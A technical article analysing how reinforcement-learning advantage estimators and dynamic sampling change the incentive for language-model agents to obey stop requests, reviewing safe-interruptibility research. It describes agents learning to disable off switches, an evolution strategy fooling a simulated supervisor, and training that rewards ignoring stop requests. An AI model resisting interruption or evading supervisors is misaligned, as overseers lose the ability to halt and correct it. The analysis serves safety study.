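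### Risk that accumulates over an episode

Crashes can change which behaviour training favours even if the model can't affect the chance of a crash at any given step. Suppose that chance is 1% per step. Without a crash, a careful agent takes 40 steps and succeeds 95% of the time, while a hasty one takes 10 steps and succeeds 75% of the time. The careful agent avoids a crash with probability $0.99^{40}$, or 0.67, and the hasty one with probability $0.99^{10}$, or 0.90. Their expected rewards are 0.64 and 0.68, so training favours the hasty agent, although the careful one succeeds more often when there is no crash.

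This has the same effect as discounting the final reward by 1% per step. Small risks add up quickly in long episodes. In Sakib's simulated office, with a fault rate of 25% per tool call, about three quarters of episodes had at least one fault, although the agent could get past many of these by retrying or waiting.

Finishing sooner reduces the number of steps at risk. An agent could also reduce the risk at each step, which is what worried earlier researchers. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a robot that sometimes acts at random while it learns. In one trial it happens to block access to its stop button. Nobody can interrupt that trial, so the robot runs longer, earns more reward, and becomes more likely to block the button again. The robot needn't know that the button exists. Locking a door could have the same effect if the person who presses the button is on the other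 side.

Riedl and Harrison also ran a small simulation in which an agent earns points for staying in one cell of a grid. It earned 9,967 points in a trial without interruptions. When a simulated person started pressing the interrupt button only after training, it earned 5,655 and did not try to disable the button. The lost points can't influence an agent that has stopped learning, but during training the agent would earn those points for any behaviour that prevented the interruption.

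### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) gave the problem its standard formal treatment in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Without the interruptions, it would have learned to prefer the outdoor job, as the designer wanted.

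Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary override by the operator, during which a separate interruption policy chooses the agent's actions, for example by making it stand still. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still converges to the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) say more simply, in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that the agent should learn how its environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

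Whether this happens depends on how an algorithm estimates the value of an action. Q-learning adds the immediate reward to the value of the best action available in the next state, so its estimate doesn't change if the operator then forces a worse action. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so a forced worse action lowers its estimates for the actions that led to it.

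Orseau and Armstrong show the consequence with an example in which each reward counts half as much as the one before it. One action gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, for a total value of 1.8. Another gives a reward of 1 but leads to a state where the operator may force an action that gives no reward. The second option is worth 2 without interruptions, but no more than 1.75 if the operator intervenes at least half the time. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid it, while Q-learning still assigns it the higher value. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it updates its estimates using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

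These proofs assume a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, and enough exploration to try every action in every state infinitely often. The operator therefore can't always succeed in interrupting the agent early in training, although the probability of success may approach 1 later. The paper also assumes that the reward function is correct for the task. It leaves open whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, can easily be made safe in this sense.

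### What agents learned in simple environments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of the problem. An agent must walk through a corridor to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. One cell in the corridor interrupts the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends, which can take up to 100 steps. A button off the direct route disables the interruption, but reaching it makes the walk longer. An agent indifferent to interruption would ignore the button, but pressing it earns more reward on average.

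The researchers trained two agents for a million steps each. A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an elaborate version of Q-learning, did not. The researchers measured safety by the reward in uninterrupted episodes only, and warned that training on this measure could introduce its own bias.

Rainbow's result depended on the program recording "up" as the action taken when the agent tried to move left and the interruption forced it to move up. If the program had recorded "left", the agent would have learned that moving left from this cell often fails, as if the interruption were a feature of the corridor.

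Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. An on-policy algorithm learns how well its current behaviour does, whereas an off-policy one can learn about one policy while following another. They listed policy gradients among the on-policy methods that aren't safely interruptible and cited Orseau and Armstrong, who had proved this only for Sarsa.

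*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this distinction doesn't predict the behaviour. It compared four algorithms on a version of the same off-switch environment. Q-learning left the switch alone, and so did the modified Sarsa, which is on-policy. Ordinary Sarsa disabled the switch, as did an evolution strategy, a method that varies whole policies and keeps those that get the most reward.

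They argue that the deciding factor is what an algorithm optimizes. Methods that maximize the reward they actually receive take the overrides into account. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa instead look for the policy that would be best if the agent's choices were always carried out.

Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In a second environment, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves became random. The two algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that had disabled the switch avoided it.

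In a third environment, a supervisor first simulated the agent's policy and aborted the real task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. The evolution strategy learned to maximise reward by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in the real task. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both and was caught every time. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable here, since its behaviour at least reveals the flaw to the supervisor.

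### Why policy gradients take interruptions into account

Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, in only one environment, which tended to execute the actions that the policy made least likely. REINFORCE's final policy earned −0.54 on average, while the evolution strategy's earned 0.55, so REINFORCE failed to maximise reward. They didn't settle how to classify policy gradients, and they left a full explanation to future work.

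Language-model training differs from that test because nothing replaces the tokens the model wrote, and the program updates the model on those same tokens. A crash or a stop request comes from the environment, either in response to the tokens or independently of them. Under these conditions the policy-gradient derivation holds, and the average update follows the gradient of the reward the model receives, including the zeros from interrupted episodes. If the model's behaviour affects how often those zeros occur, the average update reinforces behaviour that makes them rarer.

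El Mhamdi and colleagues call a learning rule neutral if, given the state and the action, interruptions don't affect the update. GRPO isn't neutral, because a halt at step 30 changes the weight on a command written at step 3. The crash with fixed probability shows that this alone doesn't create an incentive, but it allows one to arise whenever the risk of a halt depends on what the model does.

Q-learning could be safer for language-model agents in the case of a forced halt, provided the program records the halt as an override of the agent's action. Langlois and Everitt note that if the program treats the same intervention as part of the environment, Q-learning learns to account for it too. A stop request that the model can refuse isn't an override, because obeying and ignoring it are both the model's own actions. In the example, Q-learning would estimate their values at 0 and 0.8, so the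 model would ignore the request.

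## Groups in which every episode scores zero

GRPO can discourage obeying a stop request only if another episode in the group scores higher. When all eight episodes score 0, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards don't change the model. The same happens when all eight succeed. Both are uniform groups, in which every episode has the same reward.

A uniform group can still change the model if the program uses a KL term. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, write out what is left of the objective for such a group:

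$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the term and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The update pulls the policy back towards the reference model, whatever rewards the episodes received. Suppose the reference model obeyed 95% of stop requests and training has lowered this to 90%. A group in which everyone obeys then pushes obedience back up a little. If the reference model seldom obeyed, the same term pushes obedience down. Without a KL term, these groups give no update at all.

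### How often groups are uniform

If each of $G$ episodes succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of a uniform group is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

In a group of eight episodes, the chance that all succeed or all fail is 0.8% when the model solves the task half the time and 66% when it solves the task one time in twenty.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with published success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts per problem. They calculated that 59% of groups would be uniform at $G=4$, 44% at $G=8$ and 17% at $G=64$. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. Larger groups reduce this share only up to a point, because the model solved 4.0% of the problems in none of its attempts and 7.2% in all of them. These figures are for a fixed model, but success rates change during training.

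For *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K with groups of four and logged 800 groups. Every episode failed in 54.75% of the groups and every episode succeeded in 14.50%, so 69.25% were uniform. The formula would have given 32% if the model had solved every problem with the same probability of 25%. The real rate was higher because the model almost always solved some problems and almost never solved others, and both kinds produce uniform groups. Nie and colleagues prove that such variation can only raise the rate above the one calculated from the average success probability.

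The share of uniform groups, in which every episode gets the same reward, also varies over a run. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that between 30% and 99% of the prompts in a batch produced uniform groups in two mathematics runs. Most of these groups are all zeros when a model is weak, and most are all successes once it has improved.

There are fewer measurements for agents. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Start, How to Move*, describe all-zero groups as common early in training on long tasks that reward only completion. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) gives a small count from training an agent to place daily orders in a simulated business. Both a crash and a finished run that falls short of a reference result score 0. Eight of the 16 groups of four were mixed, and the other eight contributed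 nothing. In the phone-operating agents of Hu, Cheng and colleagues, the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48% during training.

### A stop request that all eight agents receive

Suppose the message to stop is part of the task, so all eight agents rewriting the payment module receive it. If all eight obey, they all score 0, and the rewards make the model neither more nor less likely to obey.

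If one agent ignores the message and finishes the job, it is the group's only success and gets an advantage of +2.646, while each of the seven obedient agents gets −0.378. If it ignores the message but breaks a test, it scores 0 like the others. In an otherwise obedient group, GRPO therefore reinforces ignoring the message when the agent succeeds and doesn't penalise it when the agent fails.

Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of ignoring the request, and agents that ignore it always finish. All eight obey with probability $0.99^8$, or 92.3%, so 7.7% of groups are mixed. If only 80% of the agents that ignore the request finish, the share of mixed groups drops to 6.2%.

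The one-parameter model of obedience shows how strongly these groups act. In that model, $\phi$ determines the probability $c$ of obeying, and the scores for ignoring and obeying always differ by exactly 1. By Bay and Yearick's identity, a mixed group then moves $\phi$ by $-\sigma$, multiplied by the learning rate. Averaging over all groups of eight, including those that contribute nothing, gives:

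| Chance that an agent ignores the request and finishes | Mixed groups | Average push on $\phi$ per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | −0.003 |
| 1% | 7.7% | −0.026 |
| 5% | 33.7% | −0.117 |
| 10% | 57.0% | −0.209 |
| 50% | 99.2% | −0.464 |

When few episodes ignore the instruction, all-zero groups slow the loss of obedience but don't prevent it. Each mixed group makes the model somewhat more likely to ignore the instruction, which makes further mixed groups more likely. The push toward ignoring it is about 18 times as strong when 50% of episodes do so as when 1% do.

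### Halts that reach only some agents

When only one of the eight agents receives the request, GRPO usually penalises it for obeying, even if the model has never ignored a request. If each of the other seven finishes with probability 0.8, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 78,000, so at least one almost always succeeds and the obedient agent gets a negative advantage. A crash that hits one container has the same effect on that episode's advantage, but crash penalties create no incentive if the model can't influence crashes.

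The two kinds of stop request differ less in their average effects than their advantages suggest. At $c=0.99$, an obedient episode has a score of 0.01, because the model was already almost certain to obey. If the other seven episodes in its group succeed, its advantage of −2.646 moves $\phi$ by about −0.003. When all eight agents receive the request, $\phi$ moves by −0.026 on average, or again about −0.003 per request.

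A request to one agent produces a small push nearly every time. When the request goes to all eight, about twelve groups in thirteen produce no push and the remaining one produces a large push. If a training run contains only 20 groups where the request goes to all eight, there is a 20% chance that none of them is mixed and the rewards never affect obedience.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) fine-tuned a policy while an expert could trigger an emergency stop. When the program treated each stop as the end of the episode, the policy learned to avoid interventions and its success rate collapsed, even though the reward for interventions was zero throughout. Ending the episode prevented the policy from collecting the other terms in its objective, and losing those terms outweighed everything else. The method was a form of Q-learning and compared no groups, so it had no equivalent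 of an all-zero group to cancel this effect.

### Giving failures a fixed negative weight

Developers usually regard uniform groups as a waste of computation. Le and colleagues found that sampling episodes takes about half the time of a training step. All-zero groups are a particular problem on hard tasks because, as *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) points out, they contain no successful episode to reinforce. Some programs discard them and sample more. Kim and colleagues replay the first part of a successful episode and let the agent continue from there. Other methods change the advantage so that an all-zero group produces an update. Their designers intended them for wrong answers, but most of the formulas use only the rewards, so they treat eight episodes in which an obedient agent scored zero exactly like eight wrong answers.

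The simplest is the Sign advantage that Nie and colleagues tested:

$$A_i=2r_i-1.$$

A success gets +1 and a zero gets −1, regardless of how the other episodes in the group scored. This is the same as subtracting a fixed baseline of 0.5 from the reward and doubling the result. If eight obedient agents all score zero, each now gets −1.

Making everything the model sampled less likely might seem to teach it nothing about what to do instead. Nie and colleagues prove that on average it does. Let $q=1-p$ be the probability of failure. The average score vector of a failed episode is

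$$\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{failure}]=\sum_{\tau\text{ fails}}\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{q}\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\nabla q}{q}.$$

All $G$ episodes fail with probability $q^G$, and each then has weight −1. The average contribution of all-zero groups to the update is therefore

$$-q^G\,\frac{\nabla q}{q}=q^{G-1}\,\nabla p=\frac1G\,\nabla\left(1-q^G\right).$$

The last bracket is the probability that at least one of $G$ episodes succeeds. Any probability that failed episodes lose must go to other episodes, on average to the successful ones.

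When there is a stop request and the grader rewards only finished tasks, the successful episodes are those in which the model ignores the request. By the proof, groups in which the model always obeys then make ignoring the request more likely. The update is proportional to $\nabla p$, so it is weak for a model that almost never ignores a request. Nie and colleagues saw the corresponding limit on mathematics problems, where a 2-billion-parameter model that rarely found a correct answer didn't improve at all in 200 steps.

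The effect was much larger in their main experiment. With groups of four on GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 73.8% with the Sign advantage over seven runs, compared with 28.4% for ordinary GRPO advantages and 25.5% before training. A third method gave each episode in an all-zero group an advantage of only −1/4. It reached 45.9%, although its average gradient was smaller than GRPO's at the model's initial success rate. This suggests that the number of groups that contributed mattered more than the average size of the update.

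How Sign compares with GRPO depends heavily on the setting. With groups of eight, which are less often uniform, Sign scored 85.8% and GRPO 81.7%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, with the same group size, Sign scored 29.3% and GRPO 32.3% over three runs. The researchers also tested one model per method on 200 GSM8K questions, with random sampling and up to 512 tokens per answer. In that test, the untrained model already scored 81.4%, GRPO 85.3% and Sign 93.2%. Much of the 45-point gap in the main experiment may therefore reflect the test conditions, for example whether a model gives a complete answer in the expected format, rather than better arithmetic.

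### Adding an imaginary success

Fixed negative weights can make training unstable. In *NGRPO*, Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave wrong answers a weight of −1 and right answers +0.1, and training sometimes collapsed. The risk grew as the negative weight increased relative to the positive one. This may be why Nie and colleagues, who used equal weights, reported no collapse.

NGRPO keeps GRPO's normalization but adds one imaginary episode with the maximum reward when it computes the mean and standard deviation. A group of eight with no successes is thus treated as a group of nine with one. The mean is 1/9, the standard deviation is $\sqrt8/9$, and each real episode gets

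$$\hat A=-\frac{1/9}{\sqrt8/9}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt8}\approx-0.354.$$

NGRPO adds an imaginary episode with full reward to the comparison, so if all eight agents obey the request and score zero, each gets an advantage of −0.354. This penalty is nearly as large as the −0.378 that GRPO, which adds no imaginary episode, gives each obedient agent when one of the eight ignores the request and finishes the task. In that case, NGRPO gives the agent that finishes +1.871 and each obedient agent −0.535.

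Nan and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using a score that combines success rates over 1 to 256 attempts per problem. On AIME 2025, the score rose from 28.33 with GRPO to 31.28. When they removed all-wrong groups from training but kept the imaginary success and a modified clipping rule, the score was still 30.54. Most of the gain therefore came from changes to mixed groups.

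Hu, Cheng and colleagues add two imaginary rewards, a 0 and a 1. In a group of eight, the mean is then 0.1 if every episode scores 0, so all of them fall below it, and 0.9 if every episode scores 1, so all of them lie above it. Their phone-operating agents get credit for ending a task, or going back, when the screen doesn't support the instruction. If all eight agents correctly stop, they all score 1, and the method reinforces stopping. If the grader gave 0 for stopping, the method would penalise all eight. On the test cases that called for stopping or going back, the imaginary rewards alone raised the success rate from 78.29% to 79.32%.

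*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training models for operations research, compared the ordinary group mean with three interventions for uniform groups. One replaced the mean with 0.1 whenever no episode had a positive reward, which would give each obedient agent an advantage of −0.1. After runs of 200 updates, the team kept the ordinary group mean.

### Penalising the tokens the model was sure of

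Le and colleagues' method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups as they are in GRPO. In an all-wrong group, it gives token $t$ the advantage

$$\hat A_t=-\alpha\left(H_{\max}-H_t\right),$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's choice at that token, a measure of how uncertain the model was, and $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy in the same response. The best setting of $\alpha$ was 0.10. The most uncertain token gets no penalty and the most confident ones get the largest. Le and colleagues wanted to spare the points where the model was choosing between lines of reasoning, so that it could try them again later.

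When a model responds to a stop request, the formula puts some of its largest penalties on a firm agreement to stop. If the highest entropy in a response is 3 and the words "I'll stop here" have an entropy of 0.1, those words get a weight of −0.29, while a token with an entropy of 2 gets −0.10. The actual change is smaller than these weights suggest, because the gradient for a token that the model was almost certain to write is close to zero. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a related method, LENS, which penalises a wrong answer more strongly the more confident the model is in it, so it would also penalise confident obedience the most.

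In Le and colleagues' tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.79% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks with GRPO and 49.90% with RL-ZVP. Without the penalties in all-wrong groups, RL-ZVP reached 47.75%, so those penalties accounted for most of the gain. Replacing the entropy formula with a flat +1 or −1 gave 46.88%, barely better than GRPO. This conflicts with the large gains from the Sign advantage, though the two studies used different models and data, and the Sign advantage helped much less in larger groups.

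Later comparisons have been less favourable to RL-ZVP. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, RL-ZVP averaged 29.0 on text benchmarks against 28.7 for GRPO with a 0.8-billion-parameter model, and 47.5 against 47.4 with a 2-billion-parameter model. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues that uncertainty is a poor guide to whether a token was correct. Its method estimates correctness more directly and outperformed RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average when both were trained only on uniform groups.

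### Baselines from outside the group

An all-zero group can also get negative advantages when the baseline comes from outside the group, as it does with PPO's critic. Suppose a critic was trained only on uninterrupted tasks and still predicts a reward of 0.8 after a stop request arrives. If the agent obeys in all eight episodes of a group, its reply in each gets an advantage of roughly −0.8. Training the critic on these requests, which usually lead to zero reward, lowers its prediction and shrinks the penalty. If the model ignores 1% of requests and earns a reward of 1 each time by finishing the task, an accurate prediction is 0.01 and obeying gets an advantage of −0.01.

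*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) replaces the critic with a running estimate of each prompt's success rate. The program samples one episode per prompt, subtracts the estimate from its reward, then updates the estimate. Suppose the estimate for a task is 0.8 when the designer adds a stop request to the task, and each zero reward lowers the estimate by an eighth. The first three episodes in which the model obeys the request earn zero, so their advantages are −0.8, −0.7 and −0.61 before rescaling. After ten zeros, the advantage is −0.21. The penalty doesn't fade if only some attempts at the task receive a request, because successes in the other attempts keep the estimate up. A critic can avoid this problem because it takes the whole transcript, including the request, as input.

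*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the whole batch's mean reward from each episode's reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation. A batch typically contains 1,024 or more episodes from many tasks, so the penalty for obeying depends on how well the model does on unrelated tasks. If all eight agents in a group obey and score zero, each gets an advantage of −0.5 when 20% of the batch succeeds, −1 when half of it does and −2 when 80% does.

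For agents that use tools over several steps, Hu, Liu and colleagues recommend a version that first subtracts each group's mean and then rescales across the batch. An all-zero group stays at zero because the differences from each group's mean sum to zero, so their batch mean is also zero and subtracting it has no effect. The researchers say this version makes training more stable by filtering out uninformative episodes. With a 7-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems using Python, it averaged 24.10%, compared with 22.58% for GRPO and 21.85% for PPO.

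### Frequent small pushes and rare large ones

A method that penalises unanimous obedience doesn't necessarily push harder against obedience on average. The following values are for groups of eight in the one-parameter model, with a 1% chance that an agent ignores the request and certain success when it does:

| Method | Advantage of each agent when all eight obey | Average push on $\phi$ per group |
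|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | −0.026 |
| Sign advantage | −1 | −0.020 |
| NGRPO | −0.354 | −0.022 |
| RL-ZVP, with a highest entropy of 3 | −0.29 | −0.029 |
| Batch-wide baseline, half the batch succeeding | −1 | −0.020 |
| Accurate critic, no rescaling | −0.01 | −0.010 |

GRPO has a larger average push than the Sign advantage, even though 92% of its groups contribute nothing. GRPO gives +2.646 to the rare agent that ignores the request and finishes, compared with +1 under the Sign advantage. Almost half of the Sign advantage's average push comes from groups in which every agent obeyed the request.

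Sampling luck therefore matters more under GRPO. If no agent ignores a request during a run, GRPO's rewards leave obedience unchanged, whereas the Sign advantage lowers it slightly with every group. The GSM8K results for groups of four suggest that frequent small updates can teach a model more than rare large ones. If that also holds for stop requests, obedience would fall faster under the Sign advantage than the table's averages imply.

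## What dynamic sampling does to interrupted episodes

Dynamic sampling discards groups in which every episode earns the same reward, and samples more until the batch contains only groups with mixed rewards. It comes from *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. If all eight agents in a group obey a stop request and score zero, the program discards the group. The effect on obedience depends on what the program samples in its place.

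### The algorithm and its ablation

DAPO repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a batch of prompts and samples $G$ answers to each. DAPO used 512 prompts and 16 answers per prompt.
2. It scores the answers and discards every group in which all are right or all are wrong.
3. It adds the remaining groups to a buffer. If the buffer isn't full, it goes back to step 1 and draws a new batch of prompts, without changing the model.
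4. Once the buffer is full, it computes GRPO's advantages and updates the model.

DAPO introduced dynamic sampling because the number of prompts its model solved on every attempt grew during training, which left fewer groups to learn from and made each update noisier.

On AIME 2024, the base model Qwen2.5-32B reached 30% with ordinary GRPO. The team then added five changes one at a time, and the score rose to 36%, 38%, 41%, 42% and finally 50%. Dynamic sampling came last and produced the largest rise, from 42% to 50%. The team reported only one order, so the 8 points measure what dynamic sampling added to the other four changes.

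The gain from dynamic sampling was smaller in a later reproduction. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for the open-source library DAPO runs on, lists scores of 52% with dynamic sampling and 50% without it. A run that also lacked DAPO's token-level loss scored 44%, but it used different hardware and older software.

With dynamic sampling, the program generates some answers that it never trains on. The DAPO team found that total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer updates and the longest answers already took up most of the generation time. Xu and Ding object that such comparisons count updates, while the number of sampling steps is normally several times higher, for example five times.

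The method is still in use in 2026. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) applies it to mathematical proofs, with 16 attempts at each of 128 problems per batch. *MintAct* (2026), a report on agents that operate digital interfaces, adapts it to asynchronous training, in which the program generates new episodes while it updates the model. The trainer collects finished groups, dropping the uniform ones, until it has a full batch. SkyRL (2026), another open-source library, added a similar feature in July.

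### Discarding unanimous obedience

A group in which all eight agents obey gives no reward signal. DAPO also has no KL term, so discarding the group removes no pressure on the model towards or away from obedience.

Discarding uniform groups makes the update larger. Programs usually average the loss over all the episodes or tokens in a batch, so a uniform group adds nothing itself but dilutes the others. Suppose that in every group in a batch, all eight agents receive a stop request, and each has a 1% chance of ignoring it and finishing the task. Only 7.7% of the groups are then mixed. Replacing the rest with mixed groups changes the average push per group on $\phi$, the parameter that sets the probability of obeying, from −0.026 to −0.334.

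That is nearly 13 times as large, but the program also has to generate nearly 13 times as many episodes, so the push per generated episode stays the same. DAPO's optimizer, AdamW, also rescales each update by the size of recent gradients, which reduces the difference between the two runs.

### Refilling the batch with new prompts

Real batches combine stop requests with ordinary tasks, so dynamic sampling could in principle change the balance between them. It doesn't if the program refills the batch with new prompts. Suppose tasks of kind $j$ make up a share $w_j$ of the prompts and produce mixed groups with probability $m_j$. Let $g_j$ be the average update from one of their groups, counting uniform groups as zero. Among the retained groups, the average update for this kind of task rises to $g_j/m_j$. Its share of the batch becomes $w_jm_j/M$, where $M=\sum_j w_jm_j$ is the overall share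 of mixed groups. The average update is then

$$\sum_j \frac{w_jm_j}{M}\cdot\frac{g_j}{m_j}=\frac1M\sum_j w_jg_j.$$

The probability $m_j$ cancels, so the update is longer but points in the same direction as without dynamic sampling.

If the program instead keeps sampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, each kind of task keeps its original share $w_j$ of the batch, and the average update is $\sum_j w_jg_j/m_j$. Dividing by $m_j$ gives extra weight to prompts that rarely produce mixed groups, including stop requests that the model almost always obeys.

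Suppose 1% of prompts contain a stop request for all eight agents, and half of the groups on ordinary tasks are mixed. With the same 1% chance of ignoring the request and finishing, a batch of 512 groups contains on average:

| Refill rule | Mixed groups | Mixed groups with a stop request |
|---|---|---|
| No dynamic sampling | 254 | 0.4 |
| New prompts | 512 | 0.8 |
| Same prompt until mixed, without a limit | 512 | 5.1 |

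Drawing new prompts doubles both numbers. Resampling the same prompt raises the number of stop-request groups by a further factor of six, and each of these groups contains an agent that ignored the request and succeeded.

The number of mixed stop-request groups in a batch also grows as the model masters its ordinary tasks. If only 10% of ordinary groups are mixed, a batch refilled with new prompts contains about four mixed stop-request groups instead of 0.8. Without dynamic sampling, the number would stay at 0.4.

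An interruption to a single agent can determine whether the program keeps a group. Suppose a model always finishes a certain task unless its machine crashes, which happens in 2% of episodes. About 15% of groups of eight contain a crash. The program discards all the others as uniform successes, so it trains on this task only when a crash has occurred, and it usually gives the crashed episode an advantage of −2.646. If the model can't influence the crashes, these groups add only noise. If the interruptions are instead stop requests that the agent obeyed, training on these groups pushes the model towards ignoring such requests. MintAct avoids the problem with crashes by masking episodes affected by environment failures before it computes the group statistics.

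### Refill rules in training libraries

The main libraries refill the batch with new prompts. In its example configuration, verl generates answers to 1,536 prompts for an update that needs 512 mixed groups. If too few groups are mixed, it generates answers to another batch of prompts, and it stops with an error if ten batches aren't enough. The example filters on accuracy, which can differ from the full reward if the reward has other terms.

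NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes the same procedure in its own library, with groups of 16. Suppose someone used these settings on a data set containing only stop requests, and the model ignored the request and finished the task in 0.1% of episodes. Ten rounds would yield about 244 mixed groups, so the run would end with an error. NVIDIA's advice in such a case includes adjusting the number of answers per prompt. With more answers, each group would be more likely to include at least one episode in which the model ignores the request.

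slime, a library whose documentation includes THUDM's *Qwen3-4B with 8xH100*, samples 64 prompts to fill a batch of 32 and draws another 64 if too few groups are mixed. It stops as soon as it has 32 mixed groups, without waiting for the rest. This favours groups that finish quickly, so the relative frequencies may shift after all. When seven agents stop early and only one works to the end, the group will often finish before one in which all eight do the whole task.

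Other documentation is less specific. SWIFT's *DAPO* says only that the program skips uniform groups and generates more samples until the batch is full. RLinf's *Decoupled Clip and Dynamic sAmpling Policy Optimization (DAPO)* describes "resampling until a group contains both correct and incorrect answers", with at most five attempts, which suggests that the program samples the same prompt again. Xu and Ding describe DAPO itself as resampling the same prompt, although step 3 of the published DAPO algorithm draws a new batch.

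Some systems avoid repeated rounds of generation. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on agents that write database queries, draws 12 times as many candidate prompts as it needs and leaves any remaining places in the batch empty. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) uses the past share of mixed groups to estimate how many prompts it needs, then samples them all in one round.

### Sampling the same prompt again

For a prompt with success probability $p$, Xu and Ding calculate that a program needs on average

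$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$$

episodes to get at least one success and one failure. With a 1% chance of ignoring the request and finishing, that is about 100 episodes. Nearly all of them would be obedient, and the program would keep going until it found one that wasn't.

Published methods limit this search. *Neos* (2026), on agents that combine web search with visual reasoning, gives uniform groups priority for extra attempts, up to 1.5 times the normal group size. With 12 attempts instead of eight, the chance of finding an agent that ignored the request and finished the task rises from 7.7% to 11.4%. When the program cuts the group back to its normal size, it always keeps at least one success and one failure. *GDEPO* (2026) samples a prompt again only if every answer was wrong, and stops at the first round with a correct answer or at a preset limit. Five rounds of eight attempts would have a 33%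 chance of finding an agent that ignored the request and finished the task.

*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a method that also samples in stages until it gets a correct answer. If no stage produces one, the method replaces one of the wrong answers with a correct one that the model gave to the same prompt earlier in training. With stop requests, this could reinforce a single act of disobedience many times. If one agent had ignored the request early in training, the method could insert that transcript into a later group in which every agent obeyed. In a group of eight, GRPO would then give the inserted transcript an advantage of +2.646 and penalise the seven obedient agents.

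### Choosing prompts and groups by their success rate

A program can also save computation by predicting which prompts will produce mixed groups. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) describes two such methods. GRESO becomes more likely to skip a prompt with each consecutive uniform group that the prompt produces. KGPS estimates each prompt's success probability $p$ and selects the prompts with the highest expected $p(1-p)$. This value is 0.25 for a task that the model solves half the time and 0.0099 for the stop request. Both methods would therefore seldom sample a request that the model almost always obeys, which would slow the loss of obedience. They would sample the request more once the model began to ignore it more often.

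By contrast, *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) shifts later sampling towards queries that haven't yet contributed to an update, so a request that every agent obeyed would come up more often. In a related experiment, *SLAI T-Rex-V2* took attempts away from prompts that the model had always solved and gave each of the others up to 16. With 16 attempts at the stop request instead of eight, the chance of a mixed group would rise from 7.7% to 14.9%.

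Some filters also treat mixed groups differently depending on their success rate. Suppose seven agents in a group finish and one stops because its user asked it to. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) fills gaps in a batch by repeating retained groups, starting with those with the highest success rates. It would repeat this group among the first, so the penalty on the agent that stopped would count twice. *ReNCE* (2026) keeps only groups with at least one success and a success rate below a threshold well under 1. It would drop this group but keep one in which a single agent ignored a request to stop that the other seven obeyed.

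*RAGEN-2* (2026) tests filters that prioritize groups with high reward variance. These filters would give both groups low priority because each has less than half the variance of an evenly split group.

### The group mean after selection

Discarding uniform groups can also bias the group mean as an estimate of the model's success rate. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define an episode's true advantage as its reward minus $p$, the model's actual probability of success on that prompt. The mean-only advantage replaces $p$ with the group mean $\hat p=k/G$. They prove that, among mixed groups, $\hat p$ is too high on average when $p$ is below one half and too low when $p$ is above one half.

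On hard prompts, the discarded groups are mostly those with a mean of 0, so the average of the remaining means is higher. It equals

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}.$$

For $p=0.01$ and $G=8$, the expected mean reward of a mixed group is 0.129, about 13 times the true success rate. When $p$ is below $1/G$, the group mean overestimates $p$ in every mixed group, because each has at least one success and therefore a mean of at least $1/G$.

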